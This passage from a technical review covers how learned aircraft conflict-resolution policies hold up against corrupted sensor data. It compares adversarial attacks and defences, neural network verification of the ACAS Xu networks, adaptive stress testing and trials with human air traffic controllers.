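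The safety condition may also have worsened coordination. It is the same for both drones, so in a symmetrical encounter it can require both to slow down, which cancels the different roles they learned in self-play.

These results don't rule out action filters in general. Zongo and Wei tested a hand-designed filter that was added after training and limited to three speed commands, and they cite studies in which a safety condition learned together with the policy works better. An action filter can also support a formal guarantee about the final command, whereas observation filtering is only as safe as the policy's response to the corrected data.

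Observation filtering might also fail if an attacker could falsify heading, which Zongo and Wei assume to be accurate, because a head-on encounter could then look like a crossing. The filter's pessimistic observations make aircraft slow down earlier and more often, and Zongo and Wei have not measured the effect on flight time or capacity.

### Two attacks that pull in opposite directions

Both studies describe their attack as a worst case, but the attacks have opposite effects. The attack in the robust training study gives the network the input to which it assigns the lowest value. That input normally resembles a dangerous situation, so the attack works like a false alarm. The attack in the filtering study makes dangerous situations look safe.

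| | Zongo and colleagues | Zongo and Wei |
|---|---|---|
| False picture | The lowest V, so apparently dangerous | Drones further apart and diverging |
| Meaning of R | How often the data are false | How large the error is, at every step |
| R = 50% | 60-metre errors half of the time | 30-metre errors all of the time |
| Heading | Up to 5° wrong | Accurate |
| Nominal policy at the highest R reported | About 18 NMACs per episode (95%) | 0.67 NMACs per episode (100%) |

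A percentage from one study therefore says nothing about the same percentage in the other.

Neither attack directly maximises the harm in the real airspace. That harm depends on the true situation S and on the action the policy takes after receiving the false picture F. Let Q(S, u) be the expected future reward of taking action u in S. The most harmful picture minimises the average of Q(S, u) over the actions the policy would choose when shown F. Zongo and colleagues' attacker instead minimises V(F), the value the false picture would have if it were true, although their bound on the policy's performance loss uses the average of Q(S, u).

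In an invented example, an intruder is on a collision course and the ownship should slow down. The attacker can show the intruder either closer or further away than it is:

| False picture | V of the picture | What the policy does | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder closer | −0.9 | Slows down | Safe |
| Intruder further away | −0.1 | Holds speed | NMAC |

When an intruder poses a real danger, an attacker who minimises the value estimate V makes the intruder appear closer, which does no harm. Hiding the danger would cause a near mid-air collision (NMAC). When there is no real danger, hiding the intruder has no effect, but a false alarm can make a drone brake in front of the one behind it.

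In dense traffic, the nominal policy had more than 25 times as many NMACs under the value-lowering attack as under the danger-hiding attack, the opposite of what this reasoning suggests. This may be because a danger-hiding attacker can add at most about 170 metres to the apparent distance. A policy that would normally react at 500 metres then reacts at 330 metres or more, and may still have time to resolve most conflicts. The value-lowering attack also uses the network's gradients, so it may find combinations of inputs that no real encounter would produce and that the network handles badly. The danger-hiding attack only changes the geometry in a predictable direction.

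Observation filtering on accurate data is a partial check, because it acts as a constant false alarm of 42 metres per drone. It produced 0.08 NMACs per episode, far below 18, so making drones look closer together is probably not enough to explain the damage. Other possible causes include the heading errors, the use of the network's gradients, and differences between the two trained policies or in how the studies count NMACs. Testing both attacks on one policy, with the same limits and the same way of counting NMACs, would separate most of these explanations.

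Until then, "worst case" in either study means the worst case for a chosen substitute goal. The robust policy's near-zero count of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) at 35% corruption is evidence about false alarms at random moments, but it does not put a limit on how much harm an attacker could cause with 60-metre errors.

Zongo and Wei suggest that robust training and observation filtering would complement each other, but they have not tested this. It seems likely under the danger-hiding attack, but under the value-lowering attack the filter would make the situation look even more dangerous. If the attacker had already shifted the observed positions of two drones 60 metres each towards the other, the filter would shift each a further 42 metres.

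### Attacks that differ from the training attack

An attacker of a real system may not use the method that its designers trained against. A defence therefore needs its own transfer test, in which the policy is trained against one attack and tested against another.

Panda and Guo, at Cranfield University, tried to handle unfamiliar attacks by switching between policies. Their simulated drone flies to a goal while avoiding obstacles that move along fixed paths. They trained one ordinary policy and four robust ones, with each robust policy facing an opponent that controlled 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of every steering command. No single policy was best at every attack strength, so a selector chooses among them during flight.

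The selector chooses between policies using discounted Thompson sampling, which needs no retraining in flight. It attacks the system's own inputs and measures how far each policy's value estimates shift. The smaller the shift, the better the policy's record. The selector then draws a random score for each policy, centred on its record, and uses the policy with the highest score. Older results count for less, so the choice can change when the attack does.

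Panda and Guo trained the system with one obstacle and tested it over 100 episodes with four. Under the 50-step gradient attack, switching between policies gave about 5% more conflict-free paths than ordinary adversarial training and about 10% more than another robust method. Adversarial training had nearly as few total conflicts and varied less from run to run, but its paths were less efficient. One of the five policies, trained with the 30% opponent, had the smallest shift at nearly every attack strength, so switching has little room to improve on it.

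Panda and Guo also tested a type of attack absent from training, a false position with a constant bias. Switching earned higher rewards than the other methods, but the paper does not report conflicts for this test. The bias was only 0.04 to 0.06 units per step, at most 4% of the drone's 1.5-unit protection radius unless it accumulated over time. Panda and Guo call their system antifragile, meaning that it improves under attack. The selector can find the best policy in its set, but it cannot make the drone outperform that policy.

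Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) ran a clearer transfer test in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*. They started with a robust policy and trained it further on gradient-based errors that grew stronger in stages, keeping the temporal-difference errors at each stage close to those of the previous one. A temporal-difference error measures how far a network's value estimate before a step was from the reward it then received plus its new estimate. They reasoned that different attacks corrupt the data in different ways but all do their damage through these estimates, so keeping the estimates stable during training may also protect against attacks not used in training.

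The new policy was then tested, without retraining, on position spoofing that was absent from its training. Under fixed spoofing, it completed 99% to 100% of missions at every traffic density tested. The best conventional robust policy completed 20% to 24%. A policy with no robust training did better than that but much worse than the new policy.

The poor result of the conventional robust policies shows that training against one kind of attack can leave a policy worse off against another than no robust training at all. Similarly, two robust methods in Panda and Guo's spoofing test earned notably low rewards because they overcompensated for the false positions. These findings are a reason not to assume that Zongo and colleagues' robust policy would also withstand hidden danger or a slow drift. Its training penalises it for reacting differently when the data make a situation look more dangerous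 than it is, and nobody has checked whether it reacts in time when the data hide a real threat.

The new method's success is weaker evidence for conflict resolution between aircraft. Panda and colleagues trained a single drone among obstacles that keep to their paths, so an error by one aircraft could not spread to others. Mission success also doesn't measure separation. In a harder test, the spoofing changed during the flight to lure the drone towards obstacles. The policy earned the highest rewards and needed up to 22% fewer steps to finish than the best robust alternative, but neither figure measures how often the drone came too close to an obstacle.

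The two Zongo studies already contain most of what a test with many manoeuvring drones would need. Researchers could run the nominal and robust policies, each with and without observation filtering, against both the value-lowering and the danger-hiding attack. A third attack, with a position error that grows slowly in one direction, would cover the persistent errors that Zongo and colleagues left out and would be new to every defence.

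## Proofs and systematic searches for failures

A harmful input may exist even if an attack fails to find one. A proof can settle whether one exists anywhere in a stated region, such as all encounters with an intruder 1 to 2 NM away and within 5° of straight ahead. Much of the research on such proofs for aircraft uses one set of small networks, the ACAS Xu prototypes.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a left or right turn at 1.5° per second (weak) or 3° per second (strong). The original design looks up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older avionics, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in about 3 megabytes.

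These networks are early research prototypes that were trained to copy a table rather than to resolve conflicts by trial and error. Each takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds. The time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory determine which of the 45 networks runs. Each network has 300 units across six hidden layers and scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

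Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If each encounter supplied 50 different inputs, the total would be 75 million. An evenly spaced grid of that many inputs would have only about 38 values for each of the five input quantities, and a network can behave differently between those values. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that simulation therefore cannot show that a network has no faults.

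### How a proof covers every input

The units in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output y is their sum, and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

Each unit's value is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the claim. Splitting the region at x = 0 gives a tighter one. In the right half, the second unit is always zero, so y is at most 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds in the left half, so the two calculations prove the claim for all infinitely many inputs in the region.

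A network is a linear formula once we know which of its units are on and which are off, and standard methods can check that formula exactly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, looks for an input that breaks the property, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when it has to. After it had done this for about 10% of the units, the others often had only one possible state left. The search either finds a counterexample or rules out every possibility and so proves that the property holds throughout the region.

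### What Reluplex found in 2017

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The table counts pairs of one property and one network.

| Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
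| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a particular region | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 130 | 36 | 5 |

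A counterexample shows that a network breaks the property as written, but the violation may not be dangerous. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already suggested this problem, and the plan was to retrain the network.

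The proofs were slow. The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours in total, or 2.7 hours each.

### From hours to seconds

Researchers now compare verification programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where the ACAS Xu networks are a standard test. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) still call neural network verification an open problem. The ACAS Xu part of it, however, is close to solved. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three programs settled all 186 pairs of property and network within a limit of 116 seconds per pair. The programs proved the property for 139 pairs and found counterexamples for the other 47.

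That is 20 more answers than in 2017, partly because the competition runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. If the properties and networks are otherwise identical, 11 of the new answers are violations and 9 are proofs. PyRAT, one of the three programs, needed less than 3 seconds for each of the first 45 property-network pairs, which are almost certainly property 1 on each network.

The 2026 competition also had two new sets of ACAS Xu problems. Judging by its name, one set tests whether a network's scores keep moving in one direction as an input changes. All 50 properties in that set were false, so networks that satisfy the original ten properties can apparently still behave unevenly.

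A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their corrections for rounding errors didn't guarantee correct results. In the 2026 competition, two programs lost points on the ACAS Xu problems for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples, one on a single problem and the other on three. A third, unfinished program failed on 46 because of a bug. The organisers want programs eventually to output proofs that other software can check, and certification would probably need such proofs too.

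### Certified robustness

A network is certified as robust at an input if a proof shows that no error in that input, up to a stated size, changes the network's decision. Attack experiments search for errors that do change it.

Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs, with errors of five sizes, from 0.01 to 0.1, applied to every value in the input at once. At three of the inputs, no error of any tested size changed the advice. At the other two, an error of 0.05 could change it but an error of 0.025 could not. A later study, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), examined whole regions of the input space. It proved that the advice stays the same throughout 125 regions and that particular changes of advice cannot occur in another 52. The proofs do not cover inputs outside those regions.

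Training can make networks easier to certify, but it can also make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that an image classifier trained to withstand small changes to every pixel (2/255 of the brightness range) classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a program could also prove that no such change would alter the answer. When a network of the same design was trained for changes four times as large, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

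For a conflict resolver, certifying that errors leave a decision unchanged is often the wrong goal. Suppose a policy holds speed while an intruder is more than 400 metres away and slows down when it is closer. With the 60-metre errors that Zongo and colleagues allowed, the apparent distance can be wrong by 170 metres. No certificate is possible from 230 metres out to their sensing limit of 500 metres, which is most of the range in which the policy has to act. The policy has to change its decision at some distance, and near that distance an error can always alter the decision. A more useful certificate would show that every decision the errors could cause is safe, but that requires a definition of a safe decision.

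### Safe advice and unsafe flights

All ten ACAS Xu properties concern a single piece of advice, but a collision results from many. Suppose an intruder is directly ahead and the network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. The ownship's heading swings 3° one way and then back, so it flies nearly straight into the intruder, even though the network satisfies properties 3 and 4 at every step.

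To rule this out, a proof has to include the aircraft's motion, because the network's advice changes the positions that become its next input. Researchers call this closed-loop verification. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) computed which states the aircraft could reach and verified that two such systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, were safe. Both were simplified examples modelled on early versions of ACAS X.

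In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found encounters in which the prototype failed to prevent a collision. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid, so that the network had a finite number of inputs to check, and searched backwards from collisions. Starting with the states in which the aircraft have collided, their method finds every state that leads there in one step, then every state that leads to those, and so on. If the search never reaches a possible starting state, the rounded system is safe. Otherwise, they made the grid finer and searched again, until they found collisions that also occurred without rounding.

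Other researchers had proved many properties of this same kind of network. Bak and Tran point out that most verification work had studied single decisions, although the system's purpose is to avoid collisions. The 2026 competition still uses the original ten properties as its main ACAS Xu test.

It does include closed-loop problems for other machines. In one set, the network file contains a controller, a model of how the machine moves and a learned boundary around a set of safe states. The program has to prove that every state inside the boundary meets the safety limits and that the next state is also inside. If both hold, a machine that starts inside stays safe for any number of steps, as long as the model is accurate. Three programs settled all 12 problems, finding half of the boundaries valid and half invalid. The machines had two to six state variables. Two aircraft at one altitude have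 five, so a similar proof for them may be feasible.

Any such proof holds only under its assumptions about motion. If it assumes that the intruder holds its course and that the ownship turns as soon as it is told to, it doesn't cover an intruder that turns or an ownship that responds late.

### From two aircraft to many

The learned resolvers in earlier sections are much harder to verify than an ACAS Xu network, for several reasons.

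Learned conflict resolvers have more inputs, and Zongo and colleagues' network has 36. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes to check for a network with five inputs and 10³⁶ for one with 36. Real verification programs divide the ranges far more efficiently, but the difficulty still grows quickly with the number of inputs.

Many resolvers use attention, which multiplies computed quantities together and involves exponentials. Fixing every unit as on or off no longer makes the network linear, so the method that worked in 2017 doesn't apply directly. The competition's tests on small image transformers, with two or three layers, give an idea of what current verification programs can do. The overall winner verified 61.5% of the 200 problems within 100 seconds each. One program claimed 100%, but the test's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples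 and warn that the test may not expose false proofs. The problems also let each pixel change by only 1/255 of its range, whereas a resolver would need proofs over hundreds of metres and every angle of approach.

The properties to prove are also harder to state. For ACAS Xu, "clear of conflict" is plainly wrong when an intruder is close and directly ahead. When two drones meet at a crossing, whether slowing down is safe depends on what the other drone does, so a useful property has to cover several copies of the network at once. VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new format for stating properties, allows this. But a proof for two copies doesn't cover three, and attention networks accept any number of aircraft.

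A realistic first step would be a closed-loop proof for two drones on crossing routes, both running the same policy. The guarantee would be weaker than controllers need, but it would cover a case that occurs in every denser situation.

### A bound on lost performance

Zongo and colleagues took a different approach to guarantees. Besides running the simulations described in the previous section, they proved a general limit on how much a policy loses when an attacker corrupts its data:

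loss ≤ γR/(1−γ) · Qmax · √(2B)

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the study, and R is the probability that an observation is corrupted. Qmax is the largest absolute value that the expected future reward can have. B is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities for accurate and corrupted versions of the same situation. It is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

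The proof has three steps:

1. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, turns the divergence into a limit on the probabilities. On average, at most a share √(B/2) of the total probability moves from some actions to others.
2. Each action's expected reward is between −Qmax and Qmax, so moving that share costs at most 2·Qmax·√(B/2) per decision, which equals Qmax·√(2B).
3. An attacker corrupts a share R of the decisions. Adding up the losses with discounting gives the factor γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is γ/(1−γ), or 99.

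At R = 0.35, the top of the range in which the robust policy had almost no near mid-air collisions (NMACs), the factor multiplying Qmax · √(2B) is 0.99 × 0.35/0.01, or about 34.7, so the loss could be up to 34.7 · Qmax · √(2B).

A limit on the loss is informative only if it is smaller than the largest loss possible. All the rewards in this study are penalties or zero, so the expected future reward is always between −Qmax and 0, and no policy can lose more than Qmax. The bound therefore tells us something only if 34.7 · √(2B) is below 1, which requires B to be below about 0.0004. With rewards of both signs, the largest possible loss would be 2 · Qmax and the threshold for B would be about 0.0017. (The threshold is also 0.0017 with a sharper proof. Because the reward here is never positive, moving probability between actions costs at most half as much as step 2 assumes.)

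Both thresholds are very strict. At B = 0.0004, corruption can shift an average of at most 1.4 percentage points of probability between actions. If corrupted data changes the probability of slowing down from 80% to 30%, with the rest going to one other speed, the divergence for that decision is 0.53. One such decision in about 1,300 would bring the average to 0.0004, even if corruption had no effect on the others. Zongo and colleagues trained the policy to keep B small, but they don't report the value it reached, so the bound can't support any claim about this policy.

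The bound also limits lost reward, not the probability of a collision. In this study, the penalty is about 1.1 points for each second within 100 metres of an intruder and 0.08 for each second just outside, so a loss of about 1.1 points could mean one NMAC or 14 seconds of flying slightly too close. The penalty for an NMAC is always at least 1.08 points, so a limit on lost reward can be partly converted into a limit on NMACs. But limiting the loss to a hundredth of the penalty for one NMAC would require B to be below about 0.00000004.

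### What the bound actually bounds

There is a more basic problem with the result. Zongo and colleagues state it for a quantity they call the robust value, defined earlier in the paper as

V_rob(S) = average of [ r + γ·( (1−R)·V(S′) + R·min V(Ξ) ) ]

where S is the present situation, r the reward, S′ the true next situation and Ξ any false picture of S′ that the attacker could show. The term min V(Ξ) is the value of the worst-looking false picture, treated as if it were true. Subtracting V_rob from the ordinary value V leaves

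V(S) − V_rob(S) = γR · average of [ V(S′) − min V(Ξ) ]

This gap depends on how bad the false picture looks. It doesn't depend on what the policy does when it receives that picture.

A simple policy shows that the stated result can't be right for this quantity. If a drone always holds its speed, whatever it observes, its action probabilities never change, so B is zero and the bound on the loss is also zero. But if the true situation has a value of −0.2 and the attacker can make it look like one with a value of −0.6, the gap at R = 0.35 is 0.99 × 0.35 × 0.4, or about 0.14.

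The proof adds up a different quantity, the reward an aircraft loses by acting on false observations. This loss is zero for the drone that always holds its speed. The argument holds for this loss if B is averaged over the situations that arise under attack, but only for a single aircraft whose surroundings behave as before. This result is probably more useful than the published one because it concerns what happens in the airspace, not how the situation looks. The published statement should be corrected to refer to this loss.

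The proof would still have two gaps. In the simulations every drone receives corrupted data, so each drone's neighbours also behave differently, and the proof doesn't account for that change. B also covers the policy's response to only one false picture per situation, the one the attack formula produces, and a different attacker could change the policy's behaviour more. Certified robustness could close the second gap, because a verification program could in principle find the largest change in the action probabilities over all errors within the limits. The bound would then hold for any attacker who stayed within those limits, though B would probably be far above 0.0004.

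Zongo and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of their attack formula. If the slope of V changes smoothly, the error is at most proportional to the square of the size of the corruption. They note that the slope of their own network changes in jumps, so only a weaker limit applies. Under that limit, the error can grow in proportion to the corruption. They don't estimate the constant in either limit, so it is unknown how close the simulated attack came to the worst one, even by the attack's own measure.

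### Searching for the most likely collision

Adaptive stress testing uses a simulator to search for failures, giving priority to likely ones. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018) developed it while helping to validate ACAS X, which uses optimised tables.

In ordinary simulation, random number generators decide events such as sensor errors, changes of course and slow pilot responses. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning program chooses the generators' settings to try to cause an NMAC. For ACAS X, an NMAC meant two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

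*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets the program's reward at each step to the logarithm of the probability of what just happened, with an infinite penalty if the encounter ends without an NMAC. Adding these logarithms gives the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so the path with the highest total is the most likely path to an NMAC.

Suppose two paths lead to a collision. The first requires a sensor error (10% probability), a late response (10%) and a turn by the intruder (20%), for a combined probability of 1 in 500. The second requires a single event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Adding the natural logarithms of the probabilities along each path gives −6.2 and −9.2, so the program ranks the first path higher, and an engineer would probably want to fix that one first too.

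Searching for failures improves most on ordinary simulation when the failures are rare. If the most likely path to a failure has a probability of one in a million, random simulation needs about 3 million encounters for a 95% chance of producing that path at least once. A search can find it much sooner by concentrating on encounters whose early steps seem likely to lead to failure, but it isn't guaranteed to.

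Lee and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X prototypes from the FAA, searching for NMACs in encounters with two or three aircraft. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS using a differential version, which looks for encounters that one system handles and the other doesn't. This kind of search gives engineers specific encounters to study but not an overall failure rate, so it complements large-scale simulation and can't replace it.

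The method doesn't need access to the inside of the system under test, so it would work on a learned resolver of any size, even one too large to verify. It also runs whole encounters, so the simulator can produce every failure it finds, whereas a counterexample from Reluplex may be a combination of inputs that never occurs in flight. The applications listed in the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) include flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models, but not learned conflict resolvers.

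Applying adaptive stress testing to a resolver in BlueSky would mean freezing the trained policy and letting the search choose the entry times, wind, position errors, lost messages and late responses. Its results would differ from those of the attacks in the previous section, which can use any error within the limits, however unlikely. Random errors almost never all point in the direction that helps an attacker most, so the search would give that combination a very low score and look for a more likely one, perhaps two lost messages and a gust.

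The search's results depend on the probabilities in the simulator. Suppose a signal reflected off a building shifts a drone's measured position in the same direction for ten seconds. If the simulator draws a new error every second, the chance that all ten have the same sign is about 1 in 500, so the search will tend to avoid that path. If the simulator treats the reflection as one event, which is how it happens in a city, the same path may be among the most likely. The search can therefore miss a common failure because the simulator models its cause badly. Good estimates of these probabilities have to come from recorded flights.

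## Records from operations and trials with controllers

Researchers can use recorded flights to estimate some of the probabilities they need when searching for failures, such as how often aircraft lose satellite navigation or crews fail to follow an instruction. The recordings cannot show how a learned resolver performs during those events, because no air traffic control service is known to use one.

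### What is in service in 2026

In January 2026, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues wrote in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no existing system automates controllers' decisions. Several of them work for NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. Current tools flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but the controller works out what to do.

They consider ARGOS, a prototype for EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, the closest to automating decisions. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, it will propose the best conflict-free solutions and may carry them out itself in some conditions, such as night traffic. ARGOS was not in operation in January. It uses hand-written rules, so putting it into service would not test a learned policy.

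The FAA's newer AI system, SMART, solves a different problem, so its record won't show how well learned resolvers perform. The FAA launched it around Washington, D.C., in September 2026 under a contract worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. SMART predicts demand and weather hours to weeks ahead and suggests routes and departure times. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* uses "potential conflicts" to mean clashes between schedules, weather and capacity, and controllers remain responsible for separation. A local congressman has nevertheless called SMART an "unproven AI air traffic control system", according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026).

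There is therefore no field evidence on whether learned resolvers are brittle or robust. This is less certain for drones, because their operators rarely publish how their software avoids other traffic.

### A controller's exam for software

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing AI agents for air traffic control. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the project's simulated copy of the airspace that London's area control centre manages. Carvell and colleagues used the project's simulator to give two software agents a version of the exam that NATS sets its trainee controllers after a five-month basic course.

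The agents' developers could practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector. The exam used three other exercises, each half an hour long. Instructors watched the agents control the traffic and wrote reports, and an assessor then graded each skill. Aircraft had to stay at least 5 NM apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers, and Falcon searches for good flight paths with an optimisation algorithm, so neither agent was a trained neural network.

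| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The assessors failed both agents on safety, although neither lost separation. NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, regardless of the wind or how slowly pilots respond. The assessors found that Hawk failed to ensure separation in this sense six times and gave one unsafe instruction.

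Many learned resolvers would have trouble with this standard. Brittain and Wei's network chooses speeds every 12 seconds, so it can leave two aircraft on converging paths and rely on a later decision to separate them. Its reward and its 99.97% score depend only on how close aircraft came to each other. A network could therefore get every aircraft through safely and still fail the exam. The Singapore network by Pham and colleagues proposes a complete manoeuvre, so it would be easier to assess this way.

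Instructors only partly agree on how to grade the exam. When at least seven of them independently scored the same 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The instructors were about as consistent for agents as for trainees. The exam leaves out radio communication, and examiners can switch off the wind for an agent that can't handle it. Hawk's developers also revised the agent in response to the assessor's comments, and both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, so Hawk's improvement may not carry over fully to new traffic.

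According to Aerospace America, the project's next step is an experiment planned for 2026 that would give an AI agent real-time data on aircraft positions and paths. NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes agents that might one day advise controllers but mentions no live trial.

Such an experiment would expose an agent to real surveillance faults, weather and pilots. If the aircraft follow only the human controller's instructions, though, the experiment could test how sensible each of the agent's decisions looks but couldn't test whether small errors build up over several minutes. If the agent would have turned an aircraft and the controller didn't, the traffic from then on would differ from what the agent's decisions would have produced.

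### Learned advice in European simulators

SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme, has tested machine-learned advice with controllers in simulators. In its JARVIS project, a conventional tool from Airbus calculates conflict-free options, and an AI-based tool ranks them by what controllers tend to prefer. ENAC ran the first full session with Airbus in March 2025 (ENAC, 2025). Eight controllers with over ten years' experience took part, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*. They worked with the conventional tool alone, with the AI ranking, and with a ranking based on expert judgement.

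This design limits the harm that unfamiliar traffic can do. If the network ranks the options badly, the controller sees a clumsy one at the top of the list, but the conventional tool has already checked it for conflicts. That check depends on the tool's forecasts, so an unexpected wind could make every option on the list unsafe.

ENAC promised results by the end of 2025, but none appear to be public. The same is true of another SESAR exercise that ENAC (2025) hosted in June, on an AI tool that assigns flights to controllers and helps manage conflicts. The exercise measured workload, trust and awareness of the traffic.

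### The trial with 34 controllers

An earlier SESAR project, MAHALO, did publish results. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, a paper for the 2022 SESAR Innovation Days, tested machine-learning advice with 34 controllers. They analysed 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after finding faulty data for two. (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give the total as 35 in one place and 36 in another.)

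Each controller first resolved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that did the routine work and proposed a heading change for each conflict. The advice came in three kinds:

- Personal advice imitated the controller's own earlier solutions. There was too little data to train a reliable network for each person, so the researchers built these models from patterns in each controller's choices.
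- Group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- Optimised advice came from reinforcement learning, which adjusted the separation distance and look-ahead time of MVP, the geometric method.

The researchers also varied how much the display explained about the advice, from a line showing the new heading to a diagram with a written reason. Each controller did 18 runs, covering every combination of advice and explanation in two conflicts, one with the aircraft's paths crossing at 68° and the other at 134°. Controllers could accept the advice, change the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice.

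Westin and colleagues report which kinds of advice controllers accepted unchanged and which they modified, and this differed significantly in three of the four conflicts. They do not report an overall acceptance rate.

| | Italy, 68° | Sweden, 68° | Sweden, 134° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation the optimised advice aimed for | 6.6 NM | 10.7 NM | 10.5 NM |
| Generally accepted unchanged | Optimised | Personal | Personal and group |
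| Often modified | Personal and group | Optimised and group | Optimised |
| Average change in separation, optimised advice | 0.54 NM | 2.02 NM | Not given |
| Average change in separation, personal advice | 1.62 NM | 0.70 NM | Not given |

Controllers in Italy preferred the optimised advice, while those in Sweden mostly modified it. Westin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the separation distance the advice aimed for. For the 134° conflict in Sweden, when the advice came with its fullest explanation, controllers who usually kept aircraft about that far apart reduced the distance by a median of 1.05 NM, and the others by 3.24 NM. Timing may also have mattered, because the optimised advice arrived about 20 seconds into the run in Italy and 96 to 114 seconds into it in Sweden.

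Acceptance of the advice fell slightly with more explanation, but not significantly. Westin and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps controllers notice when the advice differs from their own preference. Some of the results are probably due to chance, because there were many comparisons and some groups were as small as seven.

### Advice that controllers use only some of the time

The trial suggests that aircraft will often fly a different manoeuvre from the one the resolver calculated. Taking 3.24 NM off an advised separation of 10.5 NM leaves 7.3 NM, which is safe. The same reduction from 6.6 NM would leave 3.4 NM, a loss of separation. A controller would probably not make that change deliberately, but advice with a tight margin leaves less room for adjustment.

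Partial acceptance matters more when a resolver depends on a sequence of instructions. If a controller accepts each one with 80% probability, independently of the others, the chance of accepting five in a row is 33%. The rejections would expose a network trained in a simulator where aircraft obey every instruction to traffic situations that were rare in its training. This distribution shift would occur even with perfect weather and data.

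Controllers also couldn't review every decision made by the networks in the earlier experiments. A network that chooses a speed for each of 30 aircraft every 12 seconds makes 150 decisions a minute. Most would probably be to hold speed, but the controller would still need separate, less frequent advice, and nobody has tested whether the networks work well when they can act only occasionally.

Records can also make a resolver look safer than it is when controllers accept only some of its proposals. Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposals are unsafe, and the controller rejects eight of those along with 18 of the 90 safe ones that look odd. Only two of the 74 accepted proposals are then unsafe, or 2.7%. Counting only accepted proposals would put the resolver's error rate at about a quarter of its true value. A useful log would include every proposal, with a simulation of what would have happened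 if the controller had followed the rejected ones.

### How often satellite navigation fails

Operational data are much better at showing how common a disturbance is. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal so that a receiver can't calculate a position, while spoofing replaces the signal with a false one so that the receiver calculates the wrong position. A resolver that relies on broadcast positions therefore gets missing data from jamming and false data from spoofing.

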